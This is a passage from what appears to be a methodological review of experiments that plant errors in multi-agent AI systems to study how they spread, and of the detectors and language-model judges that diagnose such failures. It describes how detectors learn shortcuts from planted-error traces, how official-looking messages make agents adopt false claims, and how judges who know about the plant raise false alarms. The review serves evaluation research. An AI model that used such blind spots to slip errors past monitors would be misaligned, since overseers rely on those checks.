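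These traces are a bigger problem for detectors than for measurements of spread. GPT-4.1, which had no training on the planted errors, found them no more easily than other errors, so ordinary agents probably don't recognize them by their wording either. But a detector trained on planted errors can learn to rely on the traces. In one system, the agent wrote no reasoning after the planted step. Judges trained on those runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

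Planted errors are most likely to leave recognizable traces when a prompt tells an agent to make a mistake, and they leave far fewer when an experimenter changes one digit in a stored record.

*DataTrace* (2026) tests how well three models can find the cause of planted faults and real incidents in data pipelines. GPT-5 did best on both, followed by GPT-5-mini and then GPT-4o-mini, though with three models the same order would turn up by chance one time in six. The success rates differed between the two sets, with GPT-5 finding the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones, perhaps because the sets had no types of fault in common. Planted errors may therefore be more useful for ranking systems than for predicting their failure rates.

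### The choice and placement of the error

Planting only plausible errors probably overstates how far an average mistake spreads and how long it lasts, because agents also make crude mistakes. In some of the unplanted failures, an agent had passed a tool a placeholder instead of a real key or file path. Experimenters can copy real mistakes from earlier runs into new ones, or plant versions that range from plausible to impossible, as in the shared-web study. Kong and colleagues took their 14 error types from a taxonomy based on more than 150 real failures, so the types are realistic, but the wording and the proportion of each type may not be.

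*Authoritative placement* also inflates spread if the error would normally come from an ordinary agent. But it is sometimes realistic. In 10 of the CaptainAgent runs, the failure began when the manager gave its experts a garbled or substituted task description, so they never received the real question. The best solution is to plant the same claim with different degrees of authority and report each result separately, as Xie and colleagues did with their plain and official-looking messages.

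*Planting one error at a time* makes it easier to identify the cause, but 34 of the 95 unplanted failures involved a second, independent fault, which came from the surrounding software in eight runs. Tests with a single planted error probably understate how much damage errors do and how long they last, because a second error can remove the source that would have exposed the first. Two errors that contradict each other could have the opposite effect.

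To find out, an experimenter can run each task clean, with error A, with error B and with both. Suppose that the clean runs never fail, A alone spoils 30% of the results and B alone spoils 20%. If the errors act independently, both together should spoil

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, or 44%.

A clearly higher share would show that they reinforce each other.

### The length of the run, the models and the judges

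*Short runs* cut off late adoptions, so they understate spread and lifetime. They can also make an error seem more permanent than it is if a later check would have removed it. In the Who&When runs, the median distance from origin to symptom was 5.5 steps, but the mean was 17.9 and the maximum 126. A ten-step experiment would cover the typical case but miss the long ones. Some effects also build up slowly, as in the stores that filled with an agent's own false conclusions. Experimenters can mark lifetimes as right-censored and let a random selection of runs continue for much longer.

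*Using one model in every role* can bias the results in either direction. Agents on the same model tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a claim that convinces one will often convince the others. The experiment then overstates spread for teams that use different models. But the other agents may be more likely to notice a planted value than an agent's own mistake, which may come from a gap they share. In that case, the experiment would understate how long the team's own errors last.

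The agent that made a mistake may be the least likely to correct it. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they corrected when the same errors were presented as someone else's. The average "blind spot", which measures this difference, was 64.5%. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the figure covers 14 open-source models without reasoning modes, so it may not apply to current agents. No agent wrote the false entry planted in a shared store, so every agent reads it as outside text. Experimenters can test whether this matters by placing the same error in an agent's own earlier output in some runs and in the shared store in others. They can also vary which model plays which role.

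Language-model judges understate spread when they miss errors and overstate it when they raise false alarms. False alarms are more likely when the judge knows about the planted error. The model that scored the paired runs for Yu and colleagues' predictions received details of the planted error and an instruction not to treat them as evidence. The rank correlation of 0.84 depends on those scores, and the researchers' later check of their judges used a different procedure. The remedy is to hide from the judge that an error was planted. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that removes all markers and labels before diagnosis.

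To check their automatic labels, He and colleagues had three reviewers assess 120 planted runs without seeing those labels, and a fourth settled any disagreements. The automatic labels for adoption matched the final human labels in 111 of the 120 runs. The reviewers' task was easier because they knew which false claim to look for. If an agent had made the error itself, they would first have had to agree on what the error was and where it began.
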